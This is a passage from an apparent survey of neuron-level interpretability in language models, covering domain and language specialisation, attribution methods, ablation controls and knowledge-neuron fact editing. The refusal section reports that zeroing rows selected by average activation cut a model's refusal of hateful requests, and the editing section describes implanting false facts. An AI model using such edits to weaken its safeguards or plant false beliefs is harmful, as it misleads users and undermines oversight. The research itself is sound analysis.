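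Vocabulary explains only a small part of the gap. When Zhou and colleagues counted only the 6 to 11 distinct tokens that appeared in every sample, 74% to 91% of the gap remained. The same token can therefore involve different neurons in a medical text and a computer program, presumably because the surrounding text differs.

Format had a large effect. Averaged over the six models and four selection sizes, the overlaps were:

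| Texts compared | Overlap between selected neurons |
|---|---|
| Same subject, both free-form text | 61% |
| Same subject, both multiple-choice | 67% |
| Same subject, one of each format | 35% |
| Different subjects, both free-form text | 15% |
| Different subjects, both multiple-choice | 21% |

Two formats of the same subject shared more neurons than two subjects in the same format, so subject mattered more than format. But changing only the format still removed almost half of the overlap. A study comparing cardiology exam questions with dermatology case notes would therefore probably find many neurons that differed between the two sets, even if the model treated the two specialties identically.

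Zhou and colleagues also switched off neurons in Qwen3-30B-A3B. Zeroing the 10% of neurons that ranked highest for either format of chat text lowered accuracy from 70% to between 49% and 51%, about chance, on WinoGrande, a two-option test of what a word in a sentence refers to. Removing the same number of neurons that ranked low for every subject left accuracy at 72%. The model therefore relies on the selected neurons for this test, but the comparison does not show that their importance is limited to chat.

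In *DART-ing Through the Drift*, Tyagi, Cen and colleagues (2026) sped up models by keeping only the MLP neurons that were most active at the start of a text. When the text moved to another subject, a model pruned this way became incoherent, while the full model did not. The neurons that suffice for one subject can therefore be inadequate for another, although a large set chosen this way also contains many neurons that every subject needs.

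How clearly subjects separate depends on the layer. *Query-Adaptive Neuron Steering for LLMs* (2026) compares the 500 most active neurons for different subjects. In layer 5, almost all pairs of subjects shared many of these neurons. In layers 15 and 25, similar subjects still shared many, but dissimilar ones shared far fewer. By layer 35, overlap had risen again. Even in the layers that best separate medicine from an unrelated subject, related branches of medicine may therefore still share many neurons.

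A label based on one subject can also be too narrow. *Embracing Anisotropy* (2026) studies single dimensions of a model's activations. If only chemistry is examined, dimension 334 looks like a reliable marker of high-school chemistry, but it also marks high-school computer science and other science subjects.

### Languages and cultures

Language and subject are hard to separate when texts in different languages also discuss different things. Chinese text contains more about China, so a neuron active on it might respond to the language, the culture or both. *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) identifies one set of neurons for languages and another for cultures, then sets aside the neurons in both. The remaining "pure" culture neurons accounted for about 76% of the effect of removing all the culture neurons in Llama-3.1-8B.

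The experimenters measured the effect of each removal on every language and culture in their dataset, using perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. Perplexity rose mainly for the targeted language or culture. This is stronger evidence of specialisation than a comparison with unrelated text, because it compares each culture with other cultures. However, it doesn't establish what the neurons contribute. Text about a culture contains characteristic names, foods and places, and removing neurons that promote those words would raise perplexity even if the model's broader knowledge of the culture were intact.

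The most selective neurons in the Modular Cognitive Architecture study also specialised in language, meaning grammar and word forms rather than a particular language such as English or Chinese. Replacing them hardly affected reasoning.

### Subfields and experts

The clearest evidence for divisions within a subject concerns whole experts in mixture-of-experts models. In *SAE Interprets MoE*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on the output of three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. A layer's output is a weighted sum of its active experts' outputs, so the researchers could calculate each expert's contribution to each SAE feature. They assigned a feature to an expert if the expert supplied, on average, at least 20% of the feature's activation by a normalised measure. In each layer, over half of the features were assigned to exactly one expert.

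In layer 30, GPT-5.5 described a sample of each expert's features and grouped the 128 experts into 11 domains. Computing had 28 experts and mathematics and reasoning had 20. Within these domains, several experts had a recognisable subfield:

| Main theme of the expert | Share of its features on that theme | Share among features of the other 127 experts |
|---|---|---|
| Java development | 86.7% | 1.9% |
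| Front-end web development | 78.6% | 3.5% |
| Geometry | 78.1% | 2.0% |
| Arithmetic and polynomials | 59.1% | 6.7% |

The comparison in the last column is very broad, because most of the other experts have nothing to do with code or mathematics. But the Java figure is low enough to show that the Java expert specialises in Java and not just in computing. Even if all the Java features outside it belonged to the other 27 computing experts, Java would make up only about 9% of their features on average.

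The boundaries between experts are not exact. Of the 20 pairs of experts in layer 30 whose features overlapped most, 19 paired experts from the same domain, such as two that both covered JavaScript. Another expert combined coding algorithms with exercise and muscle health, which suggests that an expert, like a neuron, can have unrelated roles.

These results do not establish that a single neuron specialises in Java. Each expert contains 768 neurons, and its specialisation could come from a few dedicated neurons or from combinations of many that are individually less specific. Zhuo and colleagues also did not switch the experts off, so we cannot tell from their results whether removing the Java expert would damage Java more than front-end code. It might not, because the expert's features could duplicate information that the model has elsewhere.

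### Relations

A relation, such as "is the chief executive of", is narrower than a subject in that it concerns one kind of question. In *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons specific to 12 relations in two older models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B. They scored each neuron by how well its average output on a prompt distinguished one relation from the others, then switched off the 3,000 highest-scoring neurons for each relation.

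These units differ slightly from the neurons described so far. Liu and colleagues counted a neuron's gate and up values as two units, and also counted each number in the MLP block's output as a unit, although every neuron in the layer contributes to it. About 16% of the units in the 7B model were these output numbers. The study is therefore only approximate evidence about single neurons.

For most relations, switching off the 3,000 units clearly lowered accuracy on facts about people, companies or places that the search had not used. Switching off 3,000 random units made little difference. The number of units that mattered varied widely between relations. For the constellation a star belongs to, removing only 50 units lowered accuracy from 80% to 50%, but for people's occupations, removing 50,000 still left accuracy at about 20%.

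The effects of removing units also added up. Of the 103 facts that survived the loss of the first 1,000 units but not of all 3,000, the model got only 25 wrong when just the other 2,000 were removed. Most of these facts therefore had support from both groups, which makes it hard to find a small set of units that controls a whole relation. Facts that survived the loss of all 3,000 tended to be more common in a large collection of web text, though the difference was statistically significant only in the larger model.

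Liu and colleagues removed each relation's units and tested the model on all the other relations. Some of the damage followed obvious connections. Removing the units for a person's sport affected questions about the person's playing position, although the reverse did not hold. Other effects were more surprising. For example, removing the units for a star's constellation affected questions about which continent a landmark is on. Liu and colleagues suggest that both relations involve location. This is plausible, but someone could propose a similar connection for almost any pair after seeing the result.

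Switching off the units for one relation sometimes improved a model's accuracy on another. In the 7B model, switching off units for 5 of the 11 other relations raised accuracy on people's mothers, though most of the 5 were not closely related to that relation. Switching off the units for a landmark's country improved answers about its continent in the 7B model but made them worse in the 13B model. The researchers call this interference and suggest that a smaller model has less capacity to keep relations separate.

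Small improvements are uncertain because each relation had only 50 test questions and the change was reported relative to the original accuracy. If a model originally answered 10 of the 50 correctly, one more correct answer would count as a 10% improvement. The larger losses are more convincing, as is the general finding that the units for one relation can affect others.

Each relation also had its own prompt wording, such as "The CEO of NVIDIA is?", so a unit that responds to the word "CEO" could be mistaken for one that tracks the relation. The test questions used the same templates as the search, so they could not rule this out. Translation provides a partial check, because units that responded only to English words would be unlikely to affect the same relation in other languages. Units found with English prompts usually did affect the same relation in German, Spanish, French, Chinese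 and Japanese.

The questions about mothers and fathers were the only pair that kept many of the same subjects while changing the relation, and their sets of units overlapped the most, sharing 2,053 of 3,000. The sets for occupation and sporting position shared 297, and random sets would share about 11. Mother and father are very similar relations, so some overlap is expected, but units that respond to the people themselves could also have produced it.

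### Concept hierarchies in subspaces

A model could represent a fine distinction without having separate neurons for each side. For example, the difference between two neurons' activations might separate cardiology from dermatology even if both neurons are active on both specialties. Switching off either neuron could then affect both specialties.

Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, found that models represent hierarchies in a way that would fit this picture. They studied hierarchies of locations, people, organisations, organisms and research topics in four models. For each level, they estimated a linear map from the model's vector for an item, such as Paris, to its later vector for the category above it, such as France. Inverting the map gave a direction for "part of France" and another for "part of Germany".

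Subtracting the first direction from the vector for Paris and adding the second should make the model prefer Germany to France as the continuation of "Paris is part of". Across the five domains, such edits succeeded 56% of the time in Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 0.14% for random directions of the same size. For each domain, the information that mattered for these predictions lay in a small subspace (a limited set of directions and their combinations). The subspaces differed between domains but had a similar internal arrangement.

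These results are evidence against the assumption that every category in a hierarchy needs its own neuron. They do not rule out specialised neurons, because they concern directions in the residual stream, and neurons could still write to those directions selectively. For example, one neuron's output vector could point mostly towards the "part of Germany" direction.

Of the five domains, research topics most resemble the divisions within medicine, and they were the hardest to control. Sakata and colleagues could identify a topic's broader field 53% to 69% of the time, depending on the model, but their edits changed the model's preference only 12% to 19% of the time. A distinction between subfields can therefore be fairly easy to read from a model but hard to change.

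### Testing for a cardiology neuron

A comparison between medicine and code cannot establish that a neuron belongs to cardiology, because a general medical neuron would give the same result. Suppose an experimenter switches off two different sets of neurons, with these losses in accuracy:

| Test questions | Loss from removing set A (points) | Loss from removing set B (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiology | 20 | 20 |
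| Lung disease | 18 | 4 |
| Skin disease | 17 | 1 |
| Computer code | 1 | 1 |

A study that tested only cardiology and code would find a gap of 19 points for both sets and might call both specific to cardiology. Results on the other medical specialties show that set A supports medicine in general and that only set B is fairly specific to cardiology. The same problem can arise when researchers choose the neurons. If they look for neurons that distinguish cardiology from code, they will select general medical neurons as easily as cardiology neurons.

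The necessary experiment is a sibling test, which compares a sub-domain with others at the same level of the same subject. It could work as follows:

1. Choose several medical specialties and collect questions with the same layout, similar length and similar difficulty. Difficulty matters because a small disturbance changes more answers when the model was already close to getting them wrong.
2. Write pairs of questions within each specialty that differ in one detail and have different right answers. For example, one changed test result might change which heart drug a patient should receive. As in the Modular Cognitive Architecture study, the shared wording largely cancels out when researchers score the neurons.
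3. Select neurons with half of the pairs and keep the other half for testing.
4. Switch off each specialty's neurons in turn and measure accuracy on every specialty. If cardiology suffers most whichever set is missing, it is fragile, and its neurons are not necessarily specialised.
5. Repeat the test with equally large sets of general medical neurons and of random neurons from the same layers.
6. Include ordinary sentences with words such as "heart" and "pressure", to find neurons that respond to the vocabulary of cardiology outside medicine.

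Small tests can also miss real differences between specialties. With 200 independent questions per specialty, the difference between a 10-point loss in one and a 5-point loss in another would be barely distinguishable from chance, even if no wrong answer became right. With 50 questions, as in the relation study, it would be indistinguishable from chance. Researchers would need thousands of questions to detect differences of one or two points reliably.

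Testing similar categories can show that an apparently specific result is not specific. In *Dissecting Role Cognition in Medical LLMs via Neuronal Ablation* (2025), researchers asked models to answer medical questions in roles such as a resident or a medical student, then switched off the neurons that were most active in each role. In Qwen2.5-32B, this lowered accuracy by about 5 or 6 points for the three roles with reported figures. The effect was nearly the same when the researchers swapped the neurons of the student and the resident, so the losses alone do not show that the model has separate neurons for each role. The study tested roles rather than medical specialties, so it does not show that cardiology and dermatology would behave alike.

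None of the studies described here meets all the conditions for a division within a subject, although several meet some of them:

| Study | Division | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | Tasks in four cognitive domains | Summarises losses by broad domain, not by branches such as arithmetic and logic |
| Zhou and colleagues | Whole subjects, languages and formats | Does not divide subjects into specialties |
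| *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* | Languages and cultures | Characteristic vocabulary could explain the effect |
| Zhuo and colleagues | Subfields of computing, mathematics and other domains | Studies whole experts and does not switch them off |
| Liu and colleagues | Relations | Wording differs between relations, and most have different subjects |

A first version of the sibling test could use existing data. MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions, has separate sections for several areas of medicine. MedMCQA, which supplied some of the medical questions Zhou and colleagues used, covers many medical subjects in a single exam format. Matching the vocabulary would take more work, because researchers would have to write or adapt the paired questions.

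## How neurons are selected and whether they cause the behaviour

Testing hundreds of thousands of neurons one at a time is slow, so researchers usually score them all with a faster method and intervene only on those with the highest scores. But two good scoring methods can pick almost entirely different neurons for the same behaviour, and simple methods often pick neurons that have little to do with it.

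### Highest activation

The simplest method is to run the model on text about a subject and keep the neurons with the largest average activations. This tends to select neurons that are active on any text. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct has at least 12 neurons that are always active, and Arora and colleagues had to exclude them from their results by hand. Average activation also doesn't account for a neuron's output vector, so a neuron can rank highly even if its output has no effect on the answer.

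A variant selects every neuron whose activation stays above zero for all the text in one language. *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025) uses this variant as a baseline. The method selects a large number of neurons, many of them shared between languages.

### Concentration in one category

A better method looks for neurons that are active in one category and inactive in the others. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, introduced the version that most studies of languages now use. They counted how often each neuron's gate was open in each language, then divided these shares by their total so that they summed to 1. The score is the entropy of the resulting shares p:

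entropy = −Σ p × log p

A neuron that is active on 60% of French tokens and 10% of tokens in each of four other languages has an entropy of about 1.23. A neuron equally active in all five languages has an entropy of 1.61, and one active only in French has an entropy of 0. Tang and colleagues kept the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy.

The score alone would also select neurons that are rarely active. A neuron that is active on one in ten thousand French tokens and on no tokens in other languages has a perfect score of 0. Tang and colleagues therefore required each neuron to be active on a minimum share of tokens in at least one language (51.5% in the largest Llama 2 model). *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a similar threshold for the same reason.

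A neuron can also have a low score when it is active in more than one language. A neuron that is equally active in French and Spanish, and never active elsewhere, has an entropy of 0.69, lower than the mostly French neuron's 1.23. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) points out that such shared neurons still count as language-specific.

The selection method seems to have affected the results. When Tang and colleagues set the selected neurons to zero in Llama 2 7B, perplexity rose mainly in the intended language. Doing the same to neurons chosen for being active on over 95% of a language's tokens produced no clear pattern. But in their test of the 70B model, where GPT-4 graded written answers from 1 to 10, removing the Spanish neurons lowered the average grade slightly more in French (by 1.62) than in Spanish (by 1.50).

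The count also leaves out the up value, so it doesn't measure the activation's strength or sign. A neuron can therefore have the same count in two languages even if it adds its output vector in one and subtracts it in the other.

A neuron that is active in only one language may be responding to something else about the text, such as its script. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, applied the entropy score to the same sentences in different scripts. The neurons selected for Hindi in Devanagari were largely different from those selected for Hindi in Latin letters. Across languages, the Jaccard overlap between the selections for native and Latin scripts was typically below 0.3. Shuffling the words in each sentence changed the selection much less, with overlaps often above 0.7 for languages with distinctive scripts.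 Many of the neurons selected for Hindi may therefore respond to Devanagari rather than to the language.

### Integrated gradients

Attribution methods estimate how much each neuron contributes to a number m computed from the model's output. The researcher chooses an m that measures the behaviour, such as the gap between the scores for "are" and "is". The gradient ∂m/∂v is the change in m per unit change in the neuron's activation v, for very small changes in v.

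The gradient at a single point can be misleading. Suppose a neuron's activation is 4, and m rises by 1 for each unit of activation from 0 to 2.5, then stays flat. The gradient at 4 is zero, so the neuron would get no credit for the 2.5 points it adds to m.

Integrated gradients solves this by averaging the gradient over n steps between a baseline activation v′ and the real activation v:

score = (v − v′) × (1/n) × Σ ∂m/∂v, with the gradient taken at v′ + (i/n)(v − v′) for i = 1, 2, … n

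The baseline can be zero or the neuron's activation on a contrasting prompt. If it is zero, the neuron in the example scores 2.0 with four steps and 2.4 with ten, compared with a true value of 2.5.

Each step needs its own backward pass, the calculation that produces gradients, so greater accuracy takes more computation. Researchers usually use only a few steps, and the resulting scores can be noisy in deep models.

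More steps would not remove every error. With enough steps, the score equals the effect of replacing that one neuron's activation while leaving everything before it unchanged. Redundant neurons can all score zero, because replacing any one of them doesn't change the answer. A baseline of zero can also give a high score to a neuron that is equally active on every prompt, even though it does nothing to distinguish one answer from another.

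### RelP

RelP needs only one backward pass. It treats the model as if its nonlinear parts were simple multiplications, by holding three things fixed at their values on the current prompt:

- the number by which normalisation divides the residual stream;
- the attention weights, which determine how much each position takes from the others;
- the factor 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) in SiLU, which multiplies the gate value z.

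The score is then

score = (v − v′) × ∂m_frozen/∂v

where m_frozen is the same measure of behaviour in the simplified model. Researchers use the simplified model only to calculate scores, and test the selected neurons in the original one.

RelP also halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies a neuron's gate and up values. In the worked example near the start, the gate value was 2, the up value was 3 and the activation was 5.28. With the SiLU factor fixed at 0.88, the activation is 0.88 × gate × up. Multiplying each value by its gradient gives 5.28 for both the gate and the up value, so their total credit is twice the activation. Halving both gradients brings the total back to 5.28.

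The simplification makes RelP miss some effects. Because the attention weights are fixed, RelP ignores a neuron's effect on which earlier words the model attends to. It can also miss a neuron that works by switching another one off. Suppose the first neuron lowers the second's gate value from 2 to −4. SiLU's output changes by −1.83, but the fixed factor at −4 is only 0.018, so RelP calculates a change of −0.11, even before halving. Integrated gradients would use the gradients at the values in between and capture much more of the effect.

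How much this matters depends on the task. On a benchmark for finding the attention heads and MLP blocks behind five tasks, Arora and colleagues report an average error of 0.08 for RelP and between 0.10 and 0.16 for two versions of integrated gradients. A method that uses ordinary gradients from the unmodified model also had an average error of 0.08.

### Two hundred neurons for subject–verb agreement

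Arora and colleagues at the research lab Transluce and Stanford University compared neurons with SAE features on a standard grammar task. The model is given the start of a sentence, such as "The athlete that the managers like", and should assign a higher probability to "does" than to "do". A paired prompt begins with "The athletes" instead, which makes "do" correct. For each of the task's four sentence templates, the researchers used 300 pairs to score the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B and another 40 to test the highest-scoring ones.

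They used mean ablation and measured m as the gap between the scores for the right and wrong verb forms. The formulas for faithfulness and completeness are

faithfulness = (m with everything outside the group ablated − m₀) / (m in the full model − m₀)

completeness = (m with the group ablated − m₀) / (m in the full model − m₀)

where m₀ is the result of ablating everything. If m is 5 in the full model and 1 with everything ablated, a group that keeps m at 4.6 by itself has a faithfulness of 0.9. If m falls to 1.4 when only the group is ablated, its completeness is 0.1. The ideal values are 1 and 0.

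Earlier studies made neurons look like a poor choice because they scored the entries of the MLP block's output, each of which combines contributions from every neuron in the layer. When Arora and colleagues used the neurons' activations instead, they needed groups only about a hundredth as large. When they scored neurons and SAE features with integrated gradients, the SAE features still did slightly better. Switching to RelP closed that gap, and about 200 neurons were enough for almost perfect faithfulness and completeness.

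The advantage of activations over outputs also appeared in two Gemma 2 models, and in Llama when the researchers used a baseline of zero instead of paired prompts. The connections between neurons were less compact. Starting with the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, the researchers needed about 100,000 connections to reach just over 80% faithfulness.

Many of the selected neurons made sense. In sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", the important neurons at "secretaries" were mostly in the middle layers and tracked whether the noun was plural. Those at "cars", just before the verb, were in the last layers and tracked the form of the verb. Other descriptions were puzzling. One of the highest-scoring neurons at the noun was described as being about chemical production at its positive pole and French verbs at its negative pole.

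Arora and colleagues count a neuron separately at each token position, so the number of distinct neurons could be smaller than 200. Mean ablation also replaces the other neurons' activations with averages, which preserve whatever the sentences have in common. If the averages come from the same templates, the other neurons still supply the general structure of the sentence, and the 200 only have to supply what varies, chiefly whether the subject is singular or plural. The test sentences use the same templates as the search, so the result does not show that these neurons control agreement in ordinary prose.

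### From Dallas to Austin

The second main experiment concerned questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", which require the model to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Arora and colleagues wrote 50 of these questions for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. On the Dallas question, RelP found 257 neurons that each contributed at least 0.5% of the total score of the five likeliest next tokens. The researchers then picked out 23 whose descriptions seemed especially meaningful and sorted them into six groups:

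| Group | Number of neurons |
|---|---|
| The word "capital" | 6 |
| The word "state" | 6 |
| Dallas | 2 |
| Texas | 2 |
| Answering with a capital | 4 |
| Answering "Austin" | 3 |

To test the groups, the researchers multiplied each group's activations by a number between −4 and 4. For five of the six groups, this changed the model's top answer in a way that fitted the group's description. When they suppressed the Texas neurons, for example, the top answer was still a state capital, but of another state. This is good evidence that the model computes the state as a separate step.

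Steering the "state" group did not change the top answer, even though its six neurons had high attribution scores and sensible descriptions. Neither guarantees that a neuron can control the answer. Other parts of the model may supply the same information, or the question may already make it clear enough that the answer should involve a state.

One neuron, normally active on "is" in statements about state capitals, had a strong effect by itself. Multiplying its activation by different amounts between 0 and 2 could make the model answer with the state instead of its capital on most of the 50 questions.

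The experiment has two weaknesses. The researchers chose a multiplier for each group from a wide range, which gave each group several chances to produce the expected change. They also compared the groups with one another rather than with random neurons that had equally large activations.

Both tasks are very narrow. One varies a single grammatical property in four templates, and the other uses 50 versions of one question. Arora and colleagues also studied 10,000 addition problems and found neurons whose attribution scores closely tracked the last digit of the answer. The description of one neuron for answers ending in 7 was about years in US presidential history, so searching by description would have missed its role. A similar study of opposites in nine languages found neurons for particular languages and meanings, but none for the general idea of an opposite.

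### Helpful and harmful neurons

NeuronLLM is a method for finding both the neurons that make a model better at a task and those that make it worse. In *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs*, Li, Pang and colleagues (January 2026) tested it on three models from 2023, Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Baichuan 2 7B. They used four multiple-choice tasks: classifying names, identifying types of phrase, judging sentiment and commonsense reasoning.

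A model can choose the right option by luck, so neurons unrelated to solving the problem could get credit. To reduce this risk, Li and colleagues made three versions of each question with the options in a different order, and added up each neuron's scores across them. They also counted the model as understanding a question only if it answered at least two versions correctly. Random guessing gets a four-option question right 25% of the time, but would meet this requirement only about 16% of the time if the guesses were independent.

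The scores were calculated with integrated gradients, using the probability of the right option relative to the other three. Many earlier methods used its probability among all tokens. That measure counts a neuron as helpful if it makes the model more likely to answer with any of the letters A to D, even if it doesn't help the model distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

Li and colleagues searched for neurons using five questions per task. They discarded neurons that seemed helpful on one question and harmful on another, then kept the 100 most helpful and 100 most harmful. To make the model worse, they set helpful neurons to zero and doubled harmful ones, changing 100 neurons in total, and they did the reverse to make it better. The first intervention lowered Llama 2 7B's accuracy on commonsense questions from 56% to about 28%, close to chance, and the second raised it to about 61%.

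The table gives the relative fall in accuracy, averaged over the four tasks:

| Model | Helpful and harmful neurons | Helpful neurons only | Best earlier method | Neurons shared between tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 42.1% | 34.6% | 38.5% |
| Baichuan 2 7B | 54.2% | 46.0% | 23.7% | 53.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 33.0% | 22.8% | 5.4% | 14.5% |

Random neurons and those with the highest activations had almost no effect. Some of NeuronLLM's lead comes from an uneven comparison, because Li and colleagues tried different mixtures of helpful and harmful neurons and reported the best result for each task, while the earlier methods had no harmful neurons to mix in. But NeuronLLM still did better than those methods when it used only helpful neurons.

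The last column raises more doubt about what the neurons do. Li and colleagues identified neurons that were important for more than one task. In Baichuan 2, changing 100 of them did nearly as much damage as changing the neurons chosen for each task. All four tasks use the same multiple-choice format, so many of these neurons may help the model follow the format or choose a letter. Shuffling the options to screen out lucky guesses cannot exclude such neurons.

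After removing the shared neurons, Li and colleagues found that the remaining neurons mainly affected their own tasks. Whether a neuron is harmful also depends on the task, since changes that improved commonsense reasoning could make the model worse at judging sentiment.

### An audit of seven selectors

*Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth and colleagues, 2026) compares seven selection methods in five models. The methods select rows of weight matrices in attention and MLP blocks, and a row is not always a neuron in the usual sense. Zeroing a row of the MLP's gate or up matrix switches off one neuron, but zeroing a row of its output matrix removes part of the contribution of every neuron in the layer.

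If a method ranks rows well, removing its lowest-ranked rows should do little damage. Eswar and colleagues removed the bottom 30% and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text:

| Method | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rows removed | 16.5 | 13.3 | 10.6 | 18.6 | 19.0 |
| Average of the IG and LRP rankings | 149 | 120 | 66 | 187 | 141 |
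| Integrated gradients (IG) | 603 | 993 | 98 | 229 | 135 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) | 288 | 599 | 830 | 724 | 514 |
| Average activation | 94,000 | 90,000 | 140,000 | 66,000 | 188 million |
| Weight size × input size (Wanda) | 359,000 | 347,000 | 360,000 | 19.5 million | 907,000 |
| Weight size | 364,000 | 48,000 | 1.05 million | 7.38 million | 317,000 |
| Random | 548,000 | 102,000 | 762,000 | 7.19 million | 3.16 billion |

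LRP is an older method, related to RelP, that also passes credit backwards through the layers. Combining LRP with integrated gradients gave the best result in four models and nearly the best in the fifth. Neither method was consistently better.

The differences among the bottom four methods mean little. A Llama 3 model that gave every token in its vocabulary the same probability would have a perplexity of about 128,000, so a model well above that level is broken. Even the best method did serious damage. In Llama 3.1 8B, it lowered average accuracy on eight tests from 67% to 39%, compared with about 30% for a broken model.

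How the methods rank also depends on how many rows the researchers remove. When they removed only 10% of the rows from Gemma 3 12B, average activation and Wanda left perplexity unchanged at 19.0, while integrated gradients tripled it to 57.1. These results concern the rows a model can do without, but someone looking for the cause of a behaviour needs the highest-ranked rows to be correct.

A method's consistency was a poor guide to its quality. In Llama 3.1 8B, ranking the rows by average activation gave a correlation of 0.994 between the rankings from 8 and 128 text samples. The correlation for LRP was only 0.913, yet LRP did far less damage. A method can be consistent but wrong because a neuron that is always active will rank highly in every sample.

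Eswar and colleagues then tested the top-ranked rows by trying to make models refuse harmful requests. They looked for rows that favoured compliance more on harmful requests than on similar harmless ones, and set them to zero. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct originally refused 49% of hateful requests. Zeroing rows chosen by attribution raised the refusal rate for hateful and criminal requests to between 82% and 95%, while zeroing rows chosen by average activation lowered the rate for hateful requests to 12%. These edits were large, covering 2% of the model's rows, or about 27,500.

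Integrated gradients and LRP both increased refusals, but the top 1% of rows they selected overlapped by only 3% to 6%. Different sets of rows can therefore produce the same change, so finding a set that works does not show that the model normally uses it to decide whether to refuse.

### Controls for a causal claim

The most basic control is to change the same number of random neurons in the same layers, because damage to some layers matters more. Eswar and colleagues ran this control for rows selected by LRP. On hateful requests, changing the selected rows produced a refusal rate of 81%, compared with an average of 27% for random rows. On requests about crime, the rates were 93% and 26%.

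The random neurons should also affect the residual stream as strongly as the selected ones, which neither this study nor NeuronLLM ensured. Suppose 100 selected neurons each add a vector of length 2 to the residual stream, and 100 random ones each add a vector of length 0.1. If the vectors point in unrelated directions, removing the selected neurons changes the residual stream by about 20, while removing the random ones changes it by about 1. Removing the selected neurons could do more damage simply because the change is larger. A fairer comparison would match the random neurons to the selected ones by activation multiplied by the length of the output vector.

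Researchers should also test the neurons on wording and templates not used in the search. The refusal edits carried over to a separate collection of harmful requests, with refusal rates of 76% to 98% for the hate and crime edits. However, the search had looked for rows that affect opening words such as "Unfortunately", and the program that counted refusals also responds to typical refusal phrases. A model that had learned only to begin its answers that way could have done well on both the search criterion and the refusal count.

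A causal claim also needs tests of both removing and activating the neurons. Removal tests whether they are necessary, although self-repair can hide this, and activation tests whether they are sufficient. Doubling a neuron's activation is a weak test of sufficiency because it hardly changes a value close to zero. Setting the neurons to the values they normally have during the behaviour is a better test. The refusal study tested only removal, and Eswar and colleagues say they do not claim the rows are necessary.

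Finally, researchers need to test the model on tasks that the neurons should not affect, including some that look unrelated. The refusal edits seemed precise on the harmless requests paired with the harmful ones, as the models edited for hate and crime refused at most 8% of them. But on harder cases, where harmless requests sound dangerous, attribution-based edits raised the refusal rate from 30% to between 57% and 88%. The hate and crime edits also lowered accuracy on school maths problems by 22 to 34 percentage points.

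## Editing facts through a few neurons

Editing facts is a demanding test of precise control, because an edit has to change one association without changing closely related ones. Suppose an engineer wants a model to name Cork instead of Dublin as the capital of Ireland. Researchers often insert false facts like this one because the model is unlikely to have learned them already. The model should answer "Cork" however someone words the question, but the edit should not change its answers about Ireland's currency, the capital of France or the birthplace of James Joyce, who was born in Dublin.

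### Measuring an edit

Studies of fact editing use five main measures:

- **Success.** The model gives the new answer to the prompt used for the edit, such as "The capital of Ireland is".
- **Generalisation.** It also does so when the question is reworded.
- **Locality**, or specificity. Its answers to unrelated questions stay the same.
- **Portability.** It uses the new fact in inferences. If Cork is the capital, the river that runs through the capital is the Lee. Some studies also count questions that call the subject by another name.
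- **General ability.** After many edits, it can still do mathematics, write code and pass exams.

Studies can use the same name for different tests of whether an edit succeeded. Some require the new answer to become the model's top choice, while others require only that it be more probable than the old one. An edit meant to change the answer from "Dublin" to "Cork" passes only the second test if the model then gives "Cork" a probability of 6%, "Dublin" 5% and "Galway" 40%.

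Tests of locality vary even more. Some use the same question about a different subject, and others use a different question about the same subject. An edit that does nothing gets a perfect score on both kinds. The first kind would miss an edit that made the model answer "Cork" to every question about Ireland, and the second would miss one that replaced "Dublin" with "Cork" in answers about every other subject.

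Many tests also give away part of the answer. In teacher forcing, the evaluator gives the model the correct earlier tokens and checks only whether it predicts the next one. If the answer is "Los Angeles", the model is given "Los" before it has to predict "Angeles". *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) argues that teacher forcing overstates how usable an edit is, and also scores answers that the model writes without help.

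### Knowledge neurons

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021), Dai, Dong and colleagues made the first well-known attempt to edit facts through single neurons. They used BERT, which fills in a missing word, and worded each fact about nine ways on average. For each wording, they used integrated gradients with a baseline of zero to score how much each of BERT's 36,864 neurons contributed to the probability of the right answer. They kept neurons that scored at least a fifth as high as the top one, then discarded those that did not recur in most of the wordings. This last step should remove neurons that respond to a particular phrase and leave those involved in the fact.

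Selection left about four neurons per fact. The fact that Dublin is the capital of Ireland had two, in neighbouring layers. Their average activation was 6.36 on a sentence about a trip to "the capital and largest city of Ireland" and −0.30 on one that mentioned both places without saying that Dublin was the capital. Pairs of facts with the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, compared with 0.09 for pairs with different relations.

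Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Changing neurons chosen for high activation had almost no effect. These are relative changes, so zeroing the neurons would typically lower a probability of 50% to about 35%, which may not change the answer.

To rewrite a fact, Dai and colleagues changed the output vectors of its neurons by subtracting the stored vector for the old answer and adding eight times the vector for the new one. The new answer became BERT's top choice in 34.4% of cases, compared with 0% when they did the same to random neurons. They also erased whole relations by setting 20 output vectors to zero. Erasing places of birth roughly doubled BERT's perplexity on that relation and raised it by 1.1% on others.

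The comparison with random neurons is less informative than it looks, because a new output vector has no effect if the neuron is inactive on the prompt, as most random neurons probably were. The 0% therefore shows that the chosen neurons were active on the prompt, but many neurons unrelated to the fact would have been too. Rewriting random neurons that were equally active would have been a better control.

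### ROME and MEMIT

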